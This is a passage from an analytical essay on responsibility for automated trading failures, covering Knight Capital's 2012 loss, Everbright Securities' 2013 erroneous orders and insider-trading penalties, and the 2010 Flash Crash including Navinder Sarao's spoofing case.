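MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* describes the charge against Knight as having "ignored error messages", which makes the staff sound more careless than the SEC's findings do. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and employees generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Anyone who did read one would also have needed to recognise the name of a program that had been out of use since 2003. The e-mails required no response, whereas the trader at Citigroup had to click on something to get past the warnings.

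When the market opened, senior staff saw the problem almost at once on PMON, the firm's main tool for monitoring risk. Large positions were building up in the "33 Account", which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million. If all the unwanted shares passed through it, the total was more than 3,000 times the limit:

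$3.5bn + $3.15bn = $6.65bn; $6.65bn ÷ $2m = 3,325

PMON did not display the limit, so a person watching the screen had to know it already. The tool raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and could not block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, nobody could quickly tell which system was producing them.

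Knight's staff knew early that something was badly wrong, but not what it was. Some employees sent alarmed messages to their managers within minutes, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced's *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, and that traders and their supervisors struggled to find the fault. The Journal's unnamed sources said the exchange had to call several times before it decided to shut Knight off. The SEC writes only that Knight stopped sending orders, so it is unclear who ended the trading.

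### The repair that spread the fault

Other traders were baffled that the trading went on so long. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two would have surprised him. Firms normally had a kill switch, and the traders wanted to know where Knight's was.

The SEC found that SMARS, Knight's order router, had no procedure for halting in response to its own abnormal behaviour, and that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. It did not find that disconnecting the router was technically impossible. But doing so would also have stopped legitimate customer orders, and an employee who disconnected it before finding the fault would have had to justify the decision without a written rule to rely on.

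The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse because flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Rolling back the new code was probably a sensible guess at the time, though it looks absurd in hindsight. Knight had just installed the software, so it was the obvious thing to suspect, and undoing the latest change is a common first remedy. The rollback failed because the new code was sound and the fault was on the one server that didn't have it. If the team had known about that server, it would presumably have fixed or disconnected only that one.

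Trading volumes give some indication of when the fault spread. According to an analysis reported by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, volume in all New York Stock Exchange stocks was 12% above the average for the previous seven days in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level. The repair may have caused this late peak by activating Power Peg on more servers, but the SEC does not say when the uninstallation took place.

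### The Market Access Rule

The SEC already had a rule for this kind of failure, Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. It adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. It covers trading with the broker's own money, trading on behalf of customers, and trading that customers direct themselves under the broker's identification. The SEC regards brokers as gatekeepers, so the broker is responsible for controlling orders in all three cases.

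The rule requires a broker to:

- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders outside sensible limits on price or size
- have controls to ensure that it meets its other regulatory requirements
- keep a written description of its controls
- review the controls at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply.

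The controls must be "reasonably designed", so a large loss does not by itself prove a breach. The SEC had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate for risks the firm should have considered.

Most of Knight's controls acted before orders reached SMARS, so they could not catch a fault inside it. The firm did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which should have exposed thousands of child orders for a parent that was already complete. A cap on order prices did not cover orders received before the opening auction, including all 212 parent orders in this incident. Knight also had no firm-wide limit on capital at risk that would automatically stop new orders.

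Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group had strategies that stopped automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Similarly, Citigroup's New York desk already had the hard block that its London desk lacked. People at both firms had already seen the value of an automatic stop, so it is harder to argue that the need for one was obvious only in hindsight.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls when the rule took effect, and those involved concluded that the controls satisfied it. But they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

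Knight had also received a more expensive warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test to quote prices after trading opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted the quoting system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing that specific fault without checking whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

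This was the SEC's first case under the rule, although exchanges had already brought some of their own, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

### The chief executive's certificate

The rule links a named person to a broker's algorithms through an annual certificate, which is meant to make senior management responsible for regularly checking that the controls work. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed one in March 2012, five months before the failure. Other US rules place separate duties on individual staff.

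The SEC found this certificate defective because of its wording. The rule required Joyce to certify that Knight's controls and procedures complied. The certificate instead said that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, and a firm can have a process for meeting a standard without meeting it. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that Joyce believed the certificate said what the rule required.

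The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least July 2011. If the certificate had been worded correctly, Joyce would have vouched for a system that did not comply, which would have been a more serious error than the faulty wording. Correct wording also would not have added a check to SMARS or led anyone to look for old code.

Joyce relied on a report in which eight senior employees had made similar certifications. The report contained a similar drafting error, and all eight believed that Knight complied. They had relied on reviews that did not consider a fault in the router. Joyce did know that staff were still adding key systems and controls to the written description, which perhaps should have prompted questions. Still, the certificate made Joyce responsible for controls he knew little about. Unlike a trader at a screen, a chief executive can order a better review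 and pay for it.

The SEC charged the defective certificate as a violation by the firm. Joyce was not a respondent.

### Who paid

The SEC charged only Knight Capital Americas LLC, the brokerage subsidiary, and no individuals. *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in New York University's securities enforcement database (NYU SEED), also lists the firm as the only defendant. Knight accepted a formal censure, had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and paid a $12 million penalty, which was under 3% of the trading loss.

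Investors and customers punished Knight much more heavily. Its shares fell from $10.33 to $2.58 in two days, and some large customers stopped sending it orders. The firm first put its loss at $440 million and later at $461.1 million. Wagner (2012) reported in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* that it also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. Nine investors rescued the firm with $400 million in exchange for preferred stock, which heavily diluted the existing shareholders. Employees' share awards also lost value.

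In his first public explanation, Joyce told Bloomberg Television the next day that "you cannot keep people from doing stupid things" and that this happens "when you have a culture of risk", remarks that Rexrode quotes. According to the headline of a later article, *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*, reposted by the Indonesian university BINUS, Joyce blamed the technology staff more directly. The same article reports that Knight had hired IBM to investigate how it developed software, so the firm was not treating the failure purely as individual stupidity.

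Journalists also criticised Joyce, who was an easier target than an unnamed technician. CNNMoney's *Knight's trading glitch* (2012) listed the failure among the year's dumbest moments in business and recalled how harshly Joyce had criticised Nasdaq for mishandling Facebook's stock market debut a few months earlier.

The effect on executives' pay was uneven. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report for 2012, lists the following incentive awards, excluding salaries.

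| Executive | Role | Award for 2011 | Award for 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Joyce | Chief executive | $6.6m | $0 |
| Steven Bisgay | Chief financial officer, also chief operating officer from September 2012 | $2.5m | $2.75m |
| George Sohos | Head of market making | $7.1m | $4.8m |

Joyce also forfeited $750,000 of stock from an earlier award because the failure caused Knight to miss its profit target. Nobody qualified under the regular bonus plan for 2012 for the same reason, so the board's compensation committee made discretionary awards instead. It gave particular weight to the executives' work in keeping staff, customers and funding after 1 August.

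In the autumn, Knight moved Steven Sadoff, the executive responsible for operations and technology, to a job building up other parts of the business. Bisgay took over technology, and the firm appointed its first chief risk officer. In WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital Moves Ahead with C-Level Shakeup*, Joyce explains that the changes put financial, operational and technology risk under one executive. Sadoff's move may have been a demotion, but Knight did not present it as a punishment.

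Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013, and Joyce resigned as executive chairman two days later. The new chief executive thanked Joyce for "his leadership", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). An agreement from December 2012 entitled Joyce to $7.5 million upon the merger, in place of severance pay. In *Lifetime Achievement*, a trade-press tribute from February 2014, Flanagan called Joyce "ultimately accountable" for the near-collapse but praised the response to it.

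The SEC does not report whether Knight disciplined or dismissed the technician.

### One missed copy, or a firm without checks

Popular accounts tend to reduce the failure to a single mistake. Dolfing (2019) calls it "a simple human error, easily spotted with hindsight". Seven (2014), in *Knightmare*, tells software developers about a firm that "went bankrupt in 45-minutes because of a failed deployment", and uses the story to argue for installing software automatically. Knight did not go bankrupt, and the 45 minutes began several days after the technician failed to copy the code to the eighth server. But the short version is easy to remember and partly true, because Power Peg would not have run that morning if the technician had copied the code to that server.

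The same is true of several other decisions, though. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003, retested it in 2005 or chosen a new flag in 2012. Automatic installation would probably have prevented this failure, but the router would still have had no check on its output, and the next bug could have done similar damage. Even though a firm can't count on its technicians to update every server, it can limit how much money it loses when they miss one. Knight had set no limit that would stop its orders.

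Some accounts look beyond the technician's mistake. Princeton CITP's *Wall Street software failure and a relationship to voting* attributes the failure to a lack of careful procedures. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman begin with "a small error" but treat such disruptions as a natural consequence of how share trading had changed. Their argument is close to the sociological theory that some accidents are normal in complex systems.

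The SEC's account blames the organisation and is better supported, but it also has a weakness. John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about software failures, argued in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) that people should not read the SEC's order as a post-mortem. Allspaw (2019) later called it a case study in how not to review an incident, and criticised the hindsight in public discussion of what Knight "should have" done.

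Allspaw has a point. The SEC had to establish whether a broker had broken a rule, and a list of missing controls works well for that. It is much less useful for understanding why people's actions made sense to them at the time. The order does not include what the technician had been told to do, or what the repair team believed when it removed the new code. Without those facts, nobody can say how careless either was.

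Elish's moral crumple zone fits Knight only in part. The technician controlled one copy but not the missing limits, the old program or the reused flag, yet that copy gets far more than its share of the blame in retellings. However, the technician is anonymous in them, and the official penalty fell on the firm. The customers' departure and the $143 million charge also suggest that Knight's technology lost its good reputation. The repair team looks more like the operators at Three Mile Island, who also made an accident worse by acting on a plausible but wrong reading of what they could see.

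The order's wording may help explain why the technician became the story's culprit. Apart from the chief executive who signed the certificate, the technician is the only individual whose act the SEC describes. The SEC attributes everything else to "Knight", which left the old code in place, moved the counter, reused the flag and uninstalled the good software. In its press release, the SEC (2013) attributes even the faulty installation to "Knight Capital". That is fair to the technician, but neither document singles out the people who chose to reuse the flag or to leave Power Peg on the servers for nine years.

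## Everbright Securities, August 2013: a lifetime ban after a system error

After Knight's failure, the SEC charged only the firm. A year later, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) banned four managers of a Shanghai brokerage, Everbright Securities, from the industry for life. On 16 August 2013, Everbright mistakenly sent the Shanghai Stock Exchange buy orders worth 23.4 billion yuan, about $3.8 billion. It bought 7.27 billion yuan of shares, and the main Shanghai index rose 5.96% in about two minutes. But the CSRC imposed the bans for what the managers did in the three hours after the error.

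### Turning shares into a fund

The orders came from Everbright's strategic investment department, an 18-person unit that traded with the firm's own money. That morning it was trading around an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose units people can buy and sell on an exchange like shares. This one tracked an index of 180 Shanghai stocks, so its price should have stayed close to the value of those stocks. Ouyang (欧阳), in *光大乌龙指*, an essay on the Everbright error, explains how a firm can profit when the two diverge. If the ETF is too expensive, the firm buys the shares, exchanges them for new ETF units and sells the units at once:

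Profit = price of the ETF units − cost of the shares − trading costs

If the shares cost 2,000,000 yuan, the units sell for 2,006,000 and trading costs are 2,000, the firm makes 4,000 yuan. Such price gaps close before anyone can type in orders for 180 stocks. At Everbright, a trader decided when a gap was worth trading, and software produced and sent the individual orders.

### The "re-order" button

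*内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Northwest Normal University teaching case by Zhang (张), reproduces the account Everbright published two days after the error. Before trading began, a colleague entered the trader's limit for the day, 80 million yuan, into the system. The trader sent groups of orders at 9:41, 10:13 and 11:02, each worth no more than 2 million yuan in total. Then, within two seconds of 11:05:08, the system generated 26,082 unintended orders.

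The firm's account leaves out what the trader and a programmer were doing just before this. According to Ouyang, the trader wanted to resend an order and asked the programmer how to use the "re-order" button. The programmer demonstrated by pressing it, which should have bought 24 stocks, but a coding error made the system buy 24 whole baskets of the ETF's stocks. Everbright had never tested the button, and the system had been in use for less than a month.

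Ouyang puts each basket at about 1 billion yuan, which brings the total close to the real figure. But the trader's first group of orders that morning covered 177 of the stocks for at most 2 million yuan, and 24 baskets of that size would have cost far less:

24 × 2 million = 48 million yuan

That is within the trader's limit, so confusing stocks with baskets can't be the whole explanation. The software must also have got the size of each basket wrong or sent the orders many times.

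Trying out an unfamiliar button in a live system was careless. Still, the trader and programmer had some reason to expect that the 80 million yuan limit would contain any mistake.

### Why the limits did not stop the orders

The orders came to almost 300 times the trader's limit. Everbright had designed the part of its system that generated orders, and an outside supplier, Shanghai Mingchuang Software, had built the part that sent them to the exchange. Everbright found that the supplier's part did not properly check the available funds when it sent high-frequency market orders, which buy at whatever prices are on offer. The check that should have enforced the trader's limit did not work for these orders.

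Ouyang writes that the department sat outside Everbright's firm-wide risk controls, so the risk staff knew nothing about the orders. Ouyang considers this worse than either software bug and holds senior managers, rather than the trader, mainly responsible. The department may have been given some leeway because it was successful. Its 2012 revenue was 33 times its 2011 revenue, and an executive said it had ranked first in the firm's internal performance review.

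The Shanghai Stock Exchange did not stop the orders either. Its *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* explains that brokers and banks were responsible for checking whether a buyer had enough money. Each order was within the exchange's rules on price and size. The exchange argues that the trades looked much like those of 100,000 customers each spending 70,000 yuan in its computer systems.

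The order type probably limited the damage more than any person did. Each order could buy only at the five best prices on offer, and any unfilled part was cancelled immediately. This helps explain why Everbright bought less than a third of what it ordered, and it means the trader may have had little left to cancel two minutes later.

### From the error to the announcement

The times below come from the exchange and from Zhang.

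| Time | Everbright | The exchange and the market |
|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | The system generates 26,082 orders | The index starts to jump |
| 11:07 | The trader notices, cancels orders, shuts down the order generator and begins to hedge | The exchange phones Everbright; the index peaks near 2,198 |
| 11:30 | It has sold 253 index futures | Trading stops for lunch with the index at 2,148 |
| 11:40–12:40 | Four managers meet and agree on further hedging | The exchange announces that its own systems are working normally |
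| 12:00 | It tells the exchange that its strategy trading system may be at fault | |
| 12:42 | The board secretary denies the error; the firm asks for a halt in its own shares | |
| 12:50 | | The exchange urges the firm to make an announcement before trading resumes |
| 13:00 | It starts selling ETF units and more futures | Trading resumes |
| 14:19 | It announces the problem | The index is back at 2,082 |

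Zhang gives the time of the announcement as 14:24.

Everbright now owned 7.27 billion yuan of unwanted shares, bought at prices its own mistake had pushed up. It could not sell them that day, because investors in China had to wait until the next trading day to sell shares they had just bought. A large firm could get around this rule by exchanging the shares for ETF units and selling those the same day, or by selling index futures, which would make money if the index fell. Small investors who had bought shares because the market was rising generally had too little money to do either.

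The trader sold the first futures under an internal rule that required staff to hedge when a system fault caused abnormal trading, and reported this to Yang Jianbo, the head of the department. During the lunch break, Yang met Xu Haoming, the firm's president; Yang Chizhong, the assistant president who oversaw the department; and Shen Shiguang, the head of finance. They decided to sell ETF units and many more futures, and put Yang Jianbo in charge of the sales. By the regulator's count, Everbright sold 1.85 billion yuan of ETF units and 7,130 futures contracts that day. It sold 96% of those contracts after lunch.

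Reports of a mistaken 7 billion yuan trade by Everbright were circulating by 11:47. The board secretary, Mei Jian, dismissed them as groundless. Ouyang writes that journalists reached Mei at lunch and that nobody had told Mei about the error.

The exchange had identified Everbright as the buyer by 11:06 but did not tell the public. It says it had no power to compel answers, could not verify the cause and regarded disclosure as Everbright's duty. Investors who traded after lunch, while Everbright was selling, therefore had a denial from the firm and an official statement that the exchange's systems were fine.

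### The penalties

The CSRC announced its findings on 30 August and confirmed the penalties on 15 November. It calculated that Everbright had gained 87.21 million yuan from the hedges, confiscated that sum and fined the firm five times as much:

87.21m + (5 × 87.21m) = 523.26m yuan

Most reports call the whole amount a fine. Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, converts it to $85.7 million. Xu, Shen, Yang Chizhong and Yang Jianbo each received a 600,000 yuan fine and a lifetime ban. The CSRC fined Mei 200,000 yuan for misleading the public. It also stopped the firm from trading with its own money, except in bonds and similar products, and Everbright's shares fell by the 10% daily limit, according to FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine*.

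Everbright suspended Yang Jianbo within six days of the error, and Xu resigned on 22 August, according to Caixin's *Everbright President Resigns after Trading Mistake* (2013).

The four bans were administrative penalties for insider trading, or trading on important information that the public does not have. In this case, the information was that the morning's huge purchases had been a mistake. According to press reports that Zhang summarises, the CSRC counted only the afternoon's hedges as insider trading. It also found that Everbright had broken the rules on internal controls, but based the 523 million yuan on the gains from the hedges. Yang was never on trial in this dispute, unlike Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US prosecutors charged with crimes connected to the 2010 Flash Crash.

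Some press reports gave a different impression. Shanghai Daily's *Ex-broker loses 2nd conviction appeal* describes Yang as trying to overturn a conviction, although Yang had sued the regulator to cancel a fine and a ban. Shanghai Daily's *Insider trading lawsuit filed against Everbright* first states that the CSRC banned the four executives "for a trading error" and only later explains that the charge concerned the hedges.

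The Chinese name for the incident, *wulong zhi* (roughly "own-goal finger"), can mislead because it is the usual term for a typing mistake. CNN (2013) reported that many observers suspected such a mistake on the day. Two days later, the CSRC blamed design faults and said it had so far found no operating error.

The regulator also blurred the distinction between poor controls and insider trading. FinanceAsia reports that the regulator wanted a harsh punishment to warn the industry about proper internal management. That is a reason to punish poor controls, but an odd reason to make an insider-trading penalty severe.

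### Yang's lawsuit

Yang sued the CSRC in Beijing in February 2014. According to *Former Everbright exec goes to court* (Cai, 2014), he claimed to have reported the error to the CSRC's Shanghai branch and to the exchange, and then to have told traders to hedge on Everbright's instructions. He also argued, according to Asian Legal Business, that a trading error was not inside information and that the hedges followed the department's normal strategy rather than being an exceptional response to the mistake.

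The facts were also in dispute. Yang accused the CSRC of hiding records of its communications, according to the South China Morning Post's *Banned trader accuses CSRC of 'hiding evidence'*. Asian Legal Business found that the Shanghai exchange and the futures exchange both contested what Yang had said about them. In the Shanghai exchange's timeline, the exchange phoned Everbright first, and the people it reached said they were out of the office or did not know enough. Yang may still have reported the error later, but that would be a weak defence because the people buying Everbright's futures and ETF units still did not know about it.

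The argument about inside information is much stronger. Inside information usually concerns a company's business, such as its profits or a planned merger, and the typical offender works there. Everbright's information was instead about its own purchases of other companies' shares. Miao (缪, 2025), a law professor at Nanjing University, argues in *利用证券未公开信息交易的统一规制论* that an ordinary trading firm may buy and sell freely and has no duty to tell the market that its earlier purchases were a mistake. Miao therefore considers the case a misuse of insider-trading law, and notes that legal scholars generally doubt the outcome while the regulator and courts accept it.

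Wu Xiaoling, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, sided with the regulator. She told Cai that Everbright, as a listed company, should have admitted its mistake immediately and hedged afterwards. This does not fully answer Miao, because a listed company's duty to disclose mainly protects people who trade its own shares, and the exchange had suspended trading in Everbright's shares by 13:00.

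A better objection to the hedges is that Everbright knew its mistake had helped to push prices up, and it sold to people who did not know this. When trading stopped for lunch, the index was still 3.19% above the previous day's close. Large investors routinely keep their plans quiet, but they have not usually just moved the whole market by accident.

The Beijing First Intermediate Court ruled against Yang, and the Beijing Higher People's Court upheld that ruling. Yang promised to keep appealing. Investors won compensation from the firm in a Shanghai court, and a higher court upheld the judgment. The Shanghai court reasoned that trading without disclosing inside information can strongly affect prices and so cause losses. Bao (鲍, 2023), in *证券内幕交易损害赔偿的公私法协作*, calls this the only successful civil claim over insider trading in China.

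### Answering for the failure and for the response

Liability for a failure is separate from liability for the response to it, and Yang had far more control over the response. Nobody could have intervened in the two seconds it took to generate the orders. As head of the department, Yang presumably had some say over whether it used untested software, so he was not as powerless as the operators in Elish's cases. But the CSRC did not ban him for the department's use of that software.

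The managers had much more control over the hedges. The market was closed for an hour and a half, the exchange was pressing for an announcement, and by noon Everbright suspected its own trading system. Everbright finally announced little more than that its arbitrage system had a problem and that it was investigating. It could have published almost the same text before 13:00 and hedged afterwards, though probably at worse prices.

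Elish's moral crumple zone therefore does not fit the official case against Yang. He knew about the error, had time to think and carried out a second set of trades that the software had not started. The concept better fits some of the press coverage, which omits the hedges and makes Yang seem responsible for the bug.

Punishing the hedges was reasonable, but the lifetime ban looks too harsh for Yang in particular. The president and the executive who oversaw the department had both agreed to the plan, and an internal rule required staff to hedge after a system fault. Yang could have refused to trade until the firm made an announcement, at some risk to his job. Xu, who could simply have ordered the announcement, received the same fine and ban. An anonymous hedge fund manager told Cai that Yang's penalty was too heavy and that more people should share the responsibility. The law was also unclear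 enough that scholars still dispute whether the hedges were insider trading, which is a good reason for a lighter penalty.

### The supplier and the programmers

The CSRC penalized Everbright and five of its executives, but not the trader or the programmer who pressed the button, even though those two were closest to the failure and most likely to become a moral crumple zone. The regulator also ordered Everbright to discipline those responsible, but Zhang does not report whether the firm punished the trader or the programmer.

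The CSRC also announced no penalty for Mingchuang, the supplier. Everbright had signed a contract with Mingchuang in February 2013 for a custom system costing less than 1 million yuan. In an interview a week after the error, Mingchuang said that it had delivered the software the contract required to carry out Everbright's strategies, and that it had taken no part in anything else. Mingchuang also sold risk-control systems, so it presumably could have built a working check on funds. It is unclear whether Everbright had asked for one, and a fair division of blame between the two companies depends heavily on the answer.

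Zhang also repeats a press report that investigators found Everbright's own programmers had altered the trading software four times between the evening of 16 August and the early hours of the next day. Most of the changes were to the part that Everbright had designed itself, and the programmers may have wanted to shift responsibility onto the supplier, Mingchuang. On 18 August, after the reported changes, Everbright published its finding that the supplier's part had failed to check the available funds, so the finding calls for some caution.

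## The Flash Crash of May 2010: who was held to have caused it

US investigators placed one seller at the start of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That seller intended to sell, and its algorithm worked as specified, whereas Citigroup, Knight and Everbright all sent orders that nobody at the firm wanted. That afternoon the main US share indexes fell 5–6% in four and a half minutes, to 9–10% below their opening level, and recovered most of the loss over the next quarter of an hour. Some individual shares moved much further. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites Accenture, which fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later.

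### Selling 9% of the market

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas. Its managers feared that Europe's debt crisis would spread to the United States, and they wanted to protect their funds quickly. They decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Each contract was worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500 share index.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the firm started an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute:

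contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If volume jumps to 40,000, it sells 3,600, even if the price has fallen 5%, because the price is not part of the calculation.

The algorithm's own sales also add to the volume it follows, especially when the buyers are fast traders who quickly resell. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (Lehalle, 2013) models this loop step by step. In the simplified version below, other investors trade 10,000 contracts every minute, and fast traders resell each of the algorithm's contracts a fixed number of times within the minute.

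| Minute | Sold if nobody resells | Sold if each contract is resold 4 times | Sold if each contract is resold 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,626 |

Sales level off in the first two cases but keep growing with 12 resales. The threshold is about ten. The 9% rule is therefore harmless in this example unless other traders pass the same contracts around very quickly.

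*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) reproduces the official finding that on 6 May high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. but reduced their combined holdings by only about 2,000. Genuine buyers were also disappearing. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that waiting buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by early afternoon, before the sale began. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards.

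### Who chose the settings

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published their staffs' joint report in October 2010. It described the settings as a human decision. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the report listed three ways a customer can execute a large trade: through an intermediary, by entering orders by hand, or with an algorithm. By choosing one, the customer also decides "how much human judgment" to involve.

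In support of this, the staffs noted that only two one-day selling programmes in E-minis had been as large in the previous twelve months, and that one of them was Waddell & Reed's own. On that occasion the firm combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes, although it clearly knew of a slower method.

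The seller also had a reason not to use a price limit, which would have stopped the algorithm as the market fell and left the funds exposed to the losses their managers wanted to avoid. Lehalle, who worked for a broker, considers a 9% rate fairly ordinary and notes that traders often use 20%. In Lehalle's simplified account, the broker picks the algorithm, whereas the official report attributes the choice to the seller. If the broker recommended the settings, some of the responsibility belongs to the broker.

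On the day of publication, CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the report's emphasis. CME Group (2010) called the sale legitimate and consistent with market practice. It calculated that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. Waddell & Reed had defended the sale too, in an earlier statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. It pointed out that the sale was about 1% of the day's E-mini volume and argued that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

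These figures damage the official account less than they seem to. The joint report itself put sales before the low at about 35,000 contracts, which leaves 40,000 for the recovery. The algorithm's share also falls below 9% when volume is rising, because its rule follows the previous minute's volume. In the last column of the table, the algorithm accounts for only about 4% of trading in the first minute because so much of the other trading was in contracts it had already sold. Traders also can't have had much practice absorbing sales this large if there had been only two in a year. Still, CME Group was right that other traders did most of the selling in the worst minutes.

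Researchers also disagreed about how aggressively the algorithm sold. Nanex, a market data company, concluded that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites a study by Menkveld and Yueshen which found that half the algorithm's orders were market orders, which execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen had data from Waddell & Reed, so their finding is probably more reliable.

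Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trading account in the E-mini market and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. These findings support the official explanation but don't independently confirm it, because the joint report relied partly on an early version of the same research.

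### Thirteen minutes to stop

Someone watching the algorithm at Waddell & Reed would have had about 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the low, almost exactly as long as Citigroup spent selling shares by mistake in 2022. That person could presumably have cancelled the remaining orders. But no number had been mistyped and the program was not faulty. A falling price would have looked like the danger the firm was hedging against, and nobody there could see how many of its contracts other traders were buying and selling among themselves. It is unclear whether anyone considered stopping the sale.

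Elsewhere, some market makers switched to manual trading but could not keep up with the volume, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*.

Waddell & Reed's shares fell 5% on 14 May 2010, the day CNNMoney (2010) reported the firm's defence that it was a "bona fide hedger". The regulators accepted that the firm had only been hedging, and their joint report did not name it. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

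The trade press was less restrained, but it mostly blamed the software. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the algorithm "the face of evil behind the crash". Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, questioned the wisdom of using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for so large an order, but added that "poor timing isn't a crime". The person who chose the settings stayed anonymous, so Elish's moral crumple zone does not describe what happened at Waddell & Reed.

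### Sarao and the fake orders

Almost five years later, the US authorities said that an individual trader had contributed to the crash. On 21 April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house. The charges concerned spoofing, the practice of placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. A spoofer might place large sell orders slightly above the market price, so that other traders expect a fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders before anyone can accept them.

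Prosecutors alleged that Sarao's false orders made up around 29% of all E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash. The CFTC alleged in its complaint, quoted in Nautilus, that his activity had "directly contributed" to the fall.

Sarao initially faced 22 criminal counts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million from a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of these admissions, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, does not mention the Flash Crash, so he had not admitted causing it.

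The counts carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, but in January 2020 a judge in Chicago gave him a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

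Aldrich and colleagues tested the claim about the crash with data on E-mini orders and prices. On 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared the balance of buy and sell orders with the change in price over the next five seconds. Sarao's software typically added 2,400 contracts, spread over the fourth to seventh best selling prices. An increase of that size went with a price change of at most −0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. The market lost about 500 basis points in the crash:

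500 ÷ 0.0135 ≈ 37,000

Even this tiny effect was no longer statistically significant when Aldrich and colleagues left out 6 May. Sell orders had also been unusually heavy on several days in late April and early May when no crash followed. The researchers concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that the official explanation from 2010 was sufficient.

An average over mostly ordinary days may understate the effect of fake orders when there are almost no buyers left. Aldrich and colleagues concede they cannot rule out that other traders' algorithms reacted to orders far from the current price and helped to drive buyers away. But they add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. He had been doing much the same thing for over a year without crashing the market.

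It was fair to punish Sarao for his fake orders, which he fully controlled, but unfair to blame him alone for a crash over which he had very little control. He still isn't a good example of a moral crumple zone, because he was deceiving other traders for his own profit rather than supervising a system for somebody else. Blaming him also does little for the market's reputation, since the market was alarmingly fragile if one man with modest software could set off a crash of this size.

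### How people retell the crash

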